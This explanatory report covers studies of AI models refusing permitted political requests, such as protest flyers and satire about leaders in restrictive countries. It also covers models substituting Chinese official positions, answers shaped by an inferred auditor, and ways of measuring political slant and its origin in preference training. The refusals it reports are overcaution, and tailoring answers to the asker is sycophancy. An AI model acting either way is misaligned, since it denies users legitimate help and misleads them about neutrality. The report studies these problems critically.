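China's rules are meant to control what models write about China, but they also seem to affect answers about other countries. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions, on topics from national cuisine to human rights, about 37 countries and territories. Claude then scored how far each answer drifted from the country in question towards China.

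Asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. On sensitive topics, Kimi replaced much of the answer with official Chinese positions about a third of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so about a quarter of the time. These substitutions depended on the topic, not on whether the country was friendly to China. Questions about food, geography and history usually got normal answers.

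The language of the question also mattered. On the ten most affected topics, the share of answers with substantial Chinese government content rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. GLM-5's share rose from 8% to 62%, while Qwen's stayed at about 14%. The models answered questions on everyday subjects normally, except when the subject was Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

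The approval test is one plausible cause. If a company trains its model to give the official line whenever a question mentions human rights or ethnic minorities, the model may do so for Estonia as readily as for China. But CEIAS asked each question only once in each language, through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various companies that host the model. Some of those companies may add their own instructions, so the same model might answer differently elsewhere.

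A restriction that a model learns in training can reach users abroad because it stays with the model when somebody downloads it or builds a product on it. By contrast, a filter on a Chinese company's website affects only that website. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models treat Taiwan's sovereignty, cites research which found that the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 persisted across languages and passed to other models trained on R1's answers. A Canadian company that built a customer service chatbot on such a model could apply Chinese restrictions without knowing it.

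### The Oversight Board's study of censorship by proxy

The Oversight Board looked for similar restrictions in models whose developers mostly have no duty to censor. In March 2026 it tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, and it published the results in July. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, but the Board reports that Meta had no role in the research.

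The Board chose five jurisdictions that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each, it picked four targets, such as the office of president, a named leader, the ruling party and the government in general. It then made seven requests about each target:

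- a flyer criticising the target, for a protest in that jurisdiction
- a limerick satirising the target
- yes-or-no opinions on whether the target has done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there are good reasons to join a protest against it
- an argument that violence against the target is justified
- a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing violence against the target.

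The Board sent every request to each model five times and, because of technical failures, received 13,524 responses instead of 14,000. All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where the restrictive laws do not apply. The Board reached the models through cloud services that businesses use and switched off the services' extra content filters, so the refusals came mainly from the models themselves. An automated classifier sorted the responses and agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

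| Request | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions (%) | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and limericks | 14 | 34 |
| Opinions | 41 | 41 |
| Violent content | 94 | 92 |

Only the difference for flyers and limericks was statistically significant. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary on the Board's findings, gives a refusal rate of 45% for China.

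The averages hide large differences between models. The Board gives these refusal rates for critical flyers and limericks:

| Model | Permissive (%) | Restrictive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 59 |

GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but treated the two groups of countries alike, so it was cautious without showing censorship by proxy. Google's two models behaved very differently, so a single company-wide rule is an unlikely explanation. These models are no longer the newest, but Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in newer American models.

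Taiwan doesn't fit the general pattern. It protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Opus 4 refused to write 82.5% of the flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with an average of 47.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 47.5% and 7.5%.

The Board's figures on Taiwan for some other models contradict the rest of its report. Its table shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing 25% of requests about Taiwan, but the Board writes that this model refused no critical material. Some of the table's rows are probably mislabelled. If the figures are assigned to the models in alphabetical order, they match the rates in the Board's text, and the 25% belongs to DeepSeek-V3. The figures for the two Claude models are the same either way.

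### What the violent requests show

The models refused violent requests about restrictive and other countries at nearly equal rates, which supports the view that some of these restrictions are neutral safeguards. An argument for killing a president could contribute to a death in Chile as much as in Turkey, so a safeguard should block both, and the models mostly did. A general reluctance to discuss restrictive countries is also a less likely explanation for the gap in refusals of flyers and limericks, because no such gap appeared for violent requests or opinion questions.

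There are two reasons for caution. When models refuse more than nine requests in ten, there is little room for a difference to appear. Grok 4 Fast also did treat the countries differently, refusing 89% of violent requests about restrictive countries but only 61% about permissive ones. Given that gap, it is a little surprising that the average refusal rate across models is higher for permissive countries (94%) than for restrictive ones (92%). The Board may have swapped the two figures, since its statistical analysis also points to slightly more refusals for restrictive countries. The difference between the averages is too small to affect the conclusion.

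### Why models without a legal duty refuse

The first possible cause is training data. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found text from Chinese state-coordinated media in a public dataset that developers use to train models. In their main experiment, which Osmonbekov (2026) describes in the Fortune article *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, the team trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The new version gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time.

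Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. If language made no difference, each figure should be about 50%. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that every model they tested, including the two from outside China, promoted the official account more often in Chinese.

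This is good evidence that state media influences models without any decision by their developers. But this influence explains favourable answers in Chinese better than it explains the Board's results, which concern refusals in English. If the models had simply absorbed praise of restrictive governments, they should also have recommended supporting those governments, but in the Board's study they recommended support for them less often than for permissive ones. English text, such as news reports of trials, could still have taught the models to associate criticism of the Thai king with prison.

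Caution about users' safety fits some of the Board's results better. When models did give an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries than in permissive ones. Of the 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive countries, 57% mentioned risk in the model's reasoning, compared with 12% of such answers about permissive countries. The results for Liu and colleagues' American models also fit this explanation. These models refused requests about organising more often than requests for opinions, by about 7 percentage points when the request supported the government and about 22 when it opposed the government, which is usually more dangerous. DeepSeek-V3's answers are harder to explain this way. All 60 opinions it gave about the Chinese authorities were favourable, including those on whether they had done a good job.

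Some models appeared to defer to local law. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté law, which makes it a crime to insult the monarch, and Llama 4 Maverick wrote that criticism of leaders could be illegal in China. But both models produced all five flyers criticizing Turkey's president, even though Turkey enforces laws against such criticism, which is why the Board chose it. Local law can't explain the refusals about Taiwan either.

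A company could also have written a rule against criticising particular leaders. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make flyers about Xi Jinping "or any other political leader", but made all five about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. The Board found no sign of the general rules that the models cited. It warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable account of why it refused, so citing a policy or the law does not reveal the cause. Deliberate training is a more convincing explanation for the responses to the opinion questions, where most models either refused or answered consistently whatever the country.

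The Board acknowledges that it cannot tell these causes apart, and several could operate at once. Suzor, a Board member who led the research, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had tried to influence the chatbots.

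The companies know how they trained their models but have so far added nothing to the debate. Meta declined to comment to Osmonbekov, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. The Board cannot make them answer. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* points out that the Board has no formal way to influence the companies whose models it tested.

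### A protest flyer against the Thai king

The flyer criticising King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand is the hardest case to classify as protection or censorship. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for it, and Gemini 3 Pro refused four. Claude's refusals said the flyer could put people at risk, while Gemini's cited the law.

The case for protection is stronger than the Board's emphasis on Australia suggests. The request began by mentioning a protest in Thailand and gave no location for the user. A model could reasonably infer that somebody would hand out the flyer in Bangkok and could be arrested for it. A user who had never heard of the lèse-majesté law might be grateful to learn of it before printing the flyer.

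But as with the petition in China, that is an argument for warning the user rather than refusing. The danger comes from a government that punishes people for criticising a king, and a refusal produces the silence the law is meant to produce. Refusing also doesn't make someone who wants to protest outside the Thai embassy in Canberra any safer.

How a model treats other leaders can help show which reason fits its behaviour. If Gemini 3 Pro had been protecting users from arrest, it should have been as likely to refuse flyers against Turkey's president, but it made all five. A more direct test would be to tell the model that the protest is in Canberra and everyone involved lives in Australia. If it then wrote the flyer, user safety would be a credible reason for the earlier refusal, but if it still refused, it would be applying Thai law to Australians. The Board did not vary the user's location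 or the place of the protest, so its results leave both possibilities open.

Whatever the cause, the refusals go further than either safety or Thai law requires. A chatbot could write the flyer, explain the law and suggest that anyone in Thailand take legal advice. If Thailand ordered a company to block such flyers, the company could block them only for users in Thailand, as some social media companies do with illegal posts. The Board also wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer and which country's law it was. If a Thai law caused a refusal, a user in Canberra would then know, and could challenge the company's decision to apply that law in Australia.

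## What political slant is and how it is measured

Political slant is a consistent tendency of a model's answers to favour one political side, by a stated measure. A chatbot can have a slant even if it never refuses a political request. The measure has to be stated because whether an answer leans left or right depends on what it is compared with. Support for government-funded healthcare sounds left-wing in the United States, but many conservatives in Britain or Canada would agree with it.

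### Four reference points

Researchers mostly compare a model's answers with the views of the average voter, the midpoint between the parties, expert consensus, or an answer that gives each side equal space.

Slant can be measured against the views of the average voter, a natural baseline for anyone who thinks a chatbot should not shift public opinion. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) compared ChatGPT with the average American and reported a "concerning misalignment of values". But most voters can be wrong about a fact, and a model that corrected them would count as slanted by this measure.

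The midpoint between the parties is easy to calculate from their programmes, but it moves whenever a party changes its position. The essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* gives the example of tariffs. Most Republicans used to cite the evidence that tariffs do harm, but the party now favours them more than it did. A model that kept giving the same answer about tariffs would appear to have moved left.

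Expert consensus works well for questions such as whether vaccines are safe, but it cannot settle questions that depend on values. Criminologists can study whether the death penalty deters murder, but their findings don't determine how much weight a country should give to retribution.

Under the equal-space standard, an answer is neutral if it presents both sides. Evaluators can apply this standard without deciding who is right, but they must still decide which positions deserve space. A model could also meet the standard every time while always recommending the same side.

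Whether a text counts as slanted can depend on which of these standards is applied. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models for essays, speeches and other texts on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. Each text got a score from +2 (argued only for the change) to −2 (argued only against it), with 0 for a balanced text. Grok 4.3 averaged −0.46 and the other five models averaged +0.83. On the same scale, three of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties completely agreed with the change (+2), the Liberals disagreed (−1) and four completely disagreed (−2).

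| Reference point | Neutral score | Grok (−0.46) | Other five models (+0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 0 | Leans against | Lean in favour |
| Midpoint of the parties | −0.38 | Roughly neutral | Lean strongly in favour |
| Average voter (estimate) | −1.2 | Leans in favour | Lean very strongly in favour |
| Expert consensus | None | No verdict | No verdict |

The midpoint of the parties is (3 × 2 − 1 − 4 × 2) ÷ 8, or −0.38. The estimate for the average voter weights each party by its share of the vote in the 2022 election, in which the four parties that completely disagreed won about three-quarters of the vote. This estimate is rough because many voters disagree with their own party. Experts could say how many people would use the new category, but not whether the state should create it. So Grok's texts are slanted against the reform, neutral, or slanted in favour of it, depending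 on the standard.

Grok's average also does not show how one-sided its texts were. Of the 74 it completed, 25 were neutral, 12 favoured the reform and 37 opposed it. A model can score close to zero by writing balanced texts or by writing one-sided texts that cancel out, and a person who reads only one text would notice the difference.

### Forced-choice tests

In a forced-choice test, the model must agree, disagree or pick an option. The best-known example is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements. The researcher sends the model one statement at a time and tells it to reply only with a level of agreement. The test converts the replies to numbers and adds them up into an economic score and a social score. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used this test alongside a quiz from the Pew Research Center.

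These tests are easy to run and repeat, and they nearly always place chatbots on the left. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with three questionnaires, and 96.3% of the placements were both economically left-wing and socially libertarian.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, that such scores are fragile. They reviewed earlier work with the Political Compass and found that most of it had forced models to choose one of the options. In their own tests, models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. The answers also changed with the wording of the instruction that forced a choice, and with paraphrases of the statements. They were different again when the models could answer in their own words, as they would with a real user.

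Forced-choice tests have other weaknesses. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) warns of acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. If a test contains more left-wing statements than right-wing ones, a model that agrees with everything will look left-wing. Rozado, in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, argues that political orientation tests inevitably have calibration biases, so a model that scores to the left of zero is not necessarily to the left of the public. A model may also adjust its answers to whoever seems to be asking, which *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compares to people answering different interviewers differently.

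Later studies have partly confirmed the criticism. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn et al., 2025) classified 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that measures of slant were often unstable and that the Political Compass exaggerated the slant of some models, such as GPT-3.5. Sakhawat and colleagues, however, found that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing less than 2%. Both findings can be true, because rewording could change many individual answers without changing which models score furthest left. Forced-choice tests are probably better at comparing models than at showing how far left any of them is.

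### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referendums

Even two forced-choice tests about the same country can disagree. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. Eight leading models also voted yes or no on 48 real referendums, after reading the official summary of each. Gemini 3.1 Pro is missing from both comparisons because it refused most of the questions. Forced-choice tests often have this problem, since a model that declines to take sides drops out of the results.

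On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. The correlation between a party's left-to-right position and its agreement with a model averaged −0.77. On the referendums, the average correlation was +0.34, and five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party.

Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but are cautious about specific proposals that have costs. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 referendums and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at about the same rate. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects change regardless of its political direction will disagree with them most.

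This explanation is plausible, but the contrast between principles and specific proposals is weaker than it sounds. One Smartvote question was about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, which is as specific as many referendums. The models may also have memorized the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of the Swiss public in 47 of the 48 referendums. Contrary to Barmettler's argument, memorization could explain the shift to the centre, because a model that repeated the outcomes would agree most with the parties that had won most often. The evidence against memorization is that models matched the public about as well on referendums held after their release, though for some models there were only eight of these.

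Some models' answers depended heavily on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the referendums, while Mistral's model did so on only half. Mistral's model voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh questions.

### Open-ended tests and the Swedish election

In an open-ended test, the model answers freely, and then a person or another model rates the text for slant. Röttger's team later built a large one, IssueBench, from real users' writing requests. According to *MillStone* (2025), IssueBench put 2.49 million prompts to eight models. On American issues, all the models were closer to the Democratic Party than to the Republican Party.

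Bruinsma and colleagues adapted IssueBench for the Swedish election of September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from popular quizzes that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as press releases and letters. Each request had three versions, which called the proposal a good idea, called it a bad idea, or gave no opinion. This made 107 × 77 × 3 = 24,717 prompts, or 148,302 across the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified the texts the models wrote.

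When the prompt did not call the proposal good or bad, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. On 50 proposals, most of Grok's texts argued only in favour, and the same was true of DeepSeek's on 38. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. All six models came closest to the positions of the centre-left Social Democrats, and Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presented this as good news, with Grok as the exception.

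The finding that the models favour no party is weaker than it looks, partly because the distance measure Bruinsma and colleagues used can't easily detect a small preference in a model that usually hedges. They scored every party at +2, +1, −1 or −2 on each proposal, never at 0. A model that always wrote perfectly balanced texts would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the party with the mildest views. GPT, which wrote the most balanced texts, was between 1.52 and 1.78 points from all eight parties.

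The supposedly neutral prompts may also have invited agreement. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which assumes one side. The results on gender law suggest that many models argued for whatever the prompt proposed rather than from a political outlook. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, a progressive reform, and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a conservative one.

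Grok's results are harder to explain this way. It opposed the third legal gender but supported repealing the act (+1.92), so it took the conservative side whether that meant opposing a proposal or supporting it. On requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the other models averaged −0.03. It was also more favourable than the others to life sentences for teenagers and a ban on burqas in public. This is good evidence that Grok 4.3 differs from its competitors on migration, crime and gender, though human coders had not yet checked the classifications.

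### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, the Washington Post reported a much more one-sided result. It asked six models 30 political questions and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5, a model behind ChatGPT, presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, did so in 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

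The Post's instructions limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. Thirty words leave little room for two sides, and few people ask for political information in this form. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* repeated the test on two of the models and got similar results with the original instructions, then removed the restrictions one after another. The table shows the percentage of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

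| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| No word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8 | 0.0 |

The drop from 80% to 34% is convincing because the questions stayed the same and none of the deleted instructions mentioned politics. One deleted instruction was not to give "the essay" a title, and the author suspects that the word "essay" made the models more likely to argue for one side.

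The last row is more open to dispute. The author kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule sensibly excludes a question about whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, since most Republicans would also say no. But it could also exclude a policy that a party's leaders support and most of its voters reject, and people may well want a chatbot to explain the case for such a policy.

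An answer can also present both sides while favoring one. When newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic rescored the remaining answers more strictly, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. The same GPT-5.5 answers could therefore be accurately described as 73% left-leaning by a critic or 16% one-sided by a defender. The judging models may have scored models from their own developers too leniently, but one of them agreed with 178 of the Post's 180 original labels.

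Some of the answers the Post counted as left-leaning may also reflect evidence rather than politics. An answer that tariffs usually do harm matches expert consensus, even though it fails the equal-space standard. The death penalty is a clearer case of slant. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek generated arguments against it, although a majority of Americans have supported it for decades and the question depends mainly on values.

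### Slant as readers see it

In a third method, ordinary people judge the answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers, which produced 180,126 judgments. The questions covered subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship.

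On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a left slant in nearly all the models' answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Republicans saw a left slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. This agreement is the most useful result, because if only Republicans had seen a slant, they could have been reacting to answers they disliked. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. Models from Elon Musk's xAI came second, although the company had promised unbiased answers.

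Harrison describes two answers about the death penalty. An Alibaba model wrote that it should be abolished because it gives people no second chance, and did not mention deterrence or victims' families. People judged this answer to be left-leaning. A Google model told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that the states remain divided. Readers found answers written with this instruction less slanted, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. But even the Google answer is slightly to the left of the average American, who supports the death penalty.

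With this method, readers can mistake accuracy for slant or fail to notice a slant they share. Westwood and colleagues chose mostly questions about values to reduce this problem. Their results also reflect what Americans thought in 2025, and a Swedish reader might rate the slant of the same answers differently. Surveys this large are too expensive to repeat for every new model, and Hall told Harrison that AI could not yet predict readers' perceptions accurately. That limitation is a reason for caution about the Swedish study and the repeat of the Post's test, which both used models as judges.

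### What happens when somebody gives the model a political role

All these tests measure a model's default answers, but a business can change those with a system prompt. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answers change. They gave seven commercial models 70 statements in the style of the Political Compass, first with no political instructions and then with each of 12 personas. The personas covered the economic left and right and social libertarianism and authoritarianism, each in a moderate, an intermediate and an extreme form. One told the model that all wealth is structural theft. They asked for each answer ten times, collecting 63,700 answers in total.

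Without a persona, six of the seven models were left of centre on economics and progressive on social questions. Grok 4.3 was also progressive but slightly right of centre on economics. When the models were given personas, the persona explained about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% of the variation in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either.

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are large partly because they wrote the personas to cover the whole political range. The result still shows that none of the models held firmly to its default position. This is consistent with Sakhawat and colleagues' finding that the choice of model explains most of the variation, because they changed only the wording of the test, which moves scores much less than telling a model to answer as a revolutionary does.

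The experiment also resolves an apparent contradiction in earlier research. The models moved further when they took on the extreme right-wing economic persona (52 points on average) than the extreme left-wing one (38 points) because they started on the left. The larger shift doesn't show that they are easier to push to the right, since they ended up closer to the left-wing target (about 8 points away) than to the right-wing one (about 11).

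Default scores can also rest on a small share of a model's answers. The quiz allowed neutral replies. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview gave them 81.6% of the time, compared with 6.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so Qwen's score depends on fewer than a fifth of its answers.

### Why careful studies disagree

The task given to the models probably explains more of the disagreement between studies than any other factor. In early 2026, Danish researchers asked several leading models to take positions on statements from Danish candidate quizzes. Their conclusion is the title of the University of Copenhagen's announcement, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). Bruinsma and colleagues took their proposals from similar quizzes in a similar country but asked for essays and speeches, and found no clear preference for a party. An essay lets a model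 hedge in a way that an agree-or-disagree question does not.

The length and format of the answer matter for the same reason. OpenAI's models wrote mostly balanced texts in the Swedish test and mostly one-sided answers in the Washington Post's. Without the Post's instructions, GPT-5.5's answers were much more like the Swedish texts. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* similarly criticizes multiple-choice tests, though the company has an interest in measures that make its models look neutral.

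A text's political slant depends on the country in which it is judged. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that models look less left-wing in Sweden because Swedish politics is further left, for example on taxes and welfare. A text that favours the Democrats in the United States could be centrist in Sweden.

Model versions change quickly too, and one company's models can differ. Westwood and colleagues' respondents found DeepSeek's models close to neutral in 2025, but a year later, 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers to the Post contained only left-leaning arguments. Since the raters, questions and format also changed, these two results can't show whether DeepSeek's models moved left.

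A test can also measure how a chatbot changes users' views, rather than the slant of its text. Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left* describes a Financial Times experiment in which chatbots discussed 61 topics with simulated users. Grok moved them towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left. Users who started on the far left therefore moved right even when they talked to GPT. However, simulated users may not change their minds the way people do.

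### Findings that hold across methods

Most leading models lean left on American political questions by default. The lean appears in political quizzes, open-ended writing tasks, the Post's short answers and the judgments of readers from both parties. The repeat of the Post's test still found a moderate left lean in GPT-5.5, even though its author set out to rebut the newspaper. Because these methods have different weaknesses, they are unlikely to all err in the same direction by chance. None of them shows whether alignment training causes the lean.

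The size of the lean is much less certain. Removing a word limit and a few other instructions cut GPT-5.5's one-sided answers by more than half, so a percentage from a single test is a poor guide to what ordinary users see. There is also no good evidence that the lean is as strong outside the United States. Barmettler's questionnaire showed a lean in Switzerland, but the referendums and the Swedish writing tasks did not show one.

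Instructions easily changed models' political answers in every study that tried them. The Swedish models' answers opposed a proposal at least 97% of the time when the prompt called it a bad idea. American readers found answers less slanted when the prompt included an instruction to be neutral, and a persona could move a model's answers most of the way across the political range.

Grok differs from other models on some subjects, but it is not right-wing overall. The Post, Bruinsma and colleagues, and Bućan and colleagues all tested Grok 4.3, so a change of version cannot explain the differences between their results. Grok took conservative positions on Swedish migration and gender policy and scored slightly right of centre on economics, but in the Post's test it more often gave only left-leaning arguments than only right-leaning ones. On trans rights, its answer to the Post was exclusively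 right-leaning and matched Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that somebody intervened on that topic.

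## Whether alignment training causes the slant

Most leading chatbots lean left on American political questions. To find out why, researchers compare a base model with the version its developer released after alignment training.

The lean could come from the source text, from alignment training, or from an interaction between the two. If the source text is the cause, the base model should lean about as far left as the aligned one. If alignment training is the cause, the base model should be roughly neutral and the lean should appear only after that training. If the two interact, alignment training strengthens or brings out a tendency the base model already had, so the base model should lean slightly left and the aligned model further left.

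Comparing base models with aligned ones is difficult because a base model continues text instead of answering questions. When asked whether taxes should rise, it may write more survey questions. A neutral score can therefore mean either that the base model has no slant or that the test failed to detect one.

### How preference training can enlarge a small majority

RLHF can turn a slight preference among raters into a nearly uniform habit in the model. Suppose a user asks about the minimum wage, and the model can give answer A, which supports raising it, or answer B, which opposes raising it. The standard mathematical description of raters gives each answer a reward, r, and assumes that the gap between the rewards determines how often raters choose A:

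P(A over B) = sigmoid(rA − rB) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or ln 1.5, which is about 0.41.

During training, a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from the original in pursuit of high rewards. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy (the set of probabilities with which a model gives each answer) that best balances reward and penalty is:

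tuned probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r/β)

Tuning therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((rA − rB)/β), which here is 1.5 to the power 1/β. If β = 0.1 and the base model gives the two answers equally often, the tuned odds are 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1. The tuned model then gives A 98% of the time, although four in ten raters preferred B.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proved that this enlargement occurs in both RLHF and DPO. It reports that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the example uses the mild end of the range. The table applies the formula with β = 0.1 to other cases.

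| Base model gives A (%) | Raters who prefer A (%) | Tuned model gives A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52 | 69 |
| 50 | 55 | 88 |
| 50 | 60 | 98 |
| 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 90 | 40 | 14 |
| 99 | 40 | 63 |

When raters are evenly divided, the tuned model keeps the base model's lean. Otherwise, even a small majority usually prevails, unless the base model leaned very strongly the other way. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the base model never gives a particular answer and tuning cannot introduce it. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), if the penalty were removed altogether, the best policy would always give the answer with the highest reward, however small the majority behind it.

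The idealised calculation assumes that training continues until it reaches the best possible policy, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, and that only two answers exist. It also assumes that the raters' choices reflect their politics, when many would simply choose the better-written answer.

A real model can also give a balanced answer. If 60% of raters prefer balance to advocacy, then by the same arithmetic the model would give a balanced answer 98% of the time. Preference training can therefore amplify a majority preference for neutrality as easily as one for left-wing answers, and only evidence from actual models can show which preference it has amplified.

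### Early evidence that tuning moves models left

The claim that tuning moves models left became prominent with *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The study compared American respondents' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys with those of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models' answers were most like those of moderates and people on low incomes. The answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closer to those of liberals and people with high incomes and more education.

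On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.792 for moderates, 0.774 for liberals and 0.773 for conservatives. Its tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.705, 0.721 and 0.683 for the same groups. The tuned model was therefore less like all three groups, and it ended up closest to liberals because its score for them fell the least.

Much of this loss seems to come from the kind of enlargement that the formula predicts. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. It approved of Joe Biden 99% of the time, making it more uniform than actual Democrats. However, AI21's tuned model remained closest to moderates, so tuning does not always move a model left. The raters OpenAI described for InstructGPT resembled the groups its models matched best, but Santurkar and colleagues could not establish that the raters caused the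 match because the data behind OpenAI's commercial models was private.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, found evidence that the slant comes from the pretraining text instead. They trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, further on left-wing, right-wing or centrist news and Reddit posts, using the same text prediction as in pretraining. Left-wing text generally moved the models left on the Political Compass, and right-wing text moved them right. The largest shift came from training RoBERTa on left-wing Reddit posts, which moved its social score from 2.97 on the conservative side to 3.03 on the liberal side of a scale that runs to 10 each way. Most other shifts were small.

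Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and five base models. The chat models scored left of centre on nearly all the tests, while the base models scored near the centre. This difference is not strong evidence that alignment training causes the slant, because choosing answers at random produced almost the same scores as the base models. About 42% of the base models' replies were unusable, and in a sample Rozado checked by hand, the automatic classifications were right for only 56% of base model replies, compared with 93% for chat models. Rozado called the result inconclusive and suggested that a slant from the pretraining text might show only once a model has learned to answer questions.

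Rozado's later work, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, supports that suggestion. Base models again scored near the centre on political quizzes, but three other methods detected a very mild left lean. The quizzes probably missed it because the base models' answers were often incoherent.

### The Neutral Mask

In *The Neutral Mask* (June 2026), Tam compared the internal workings and answers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training.

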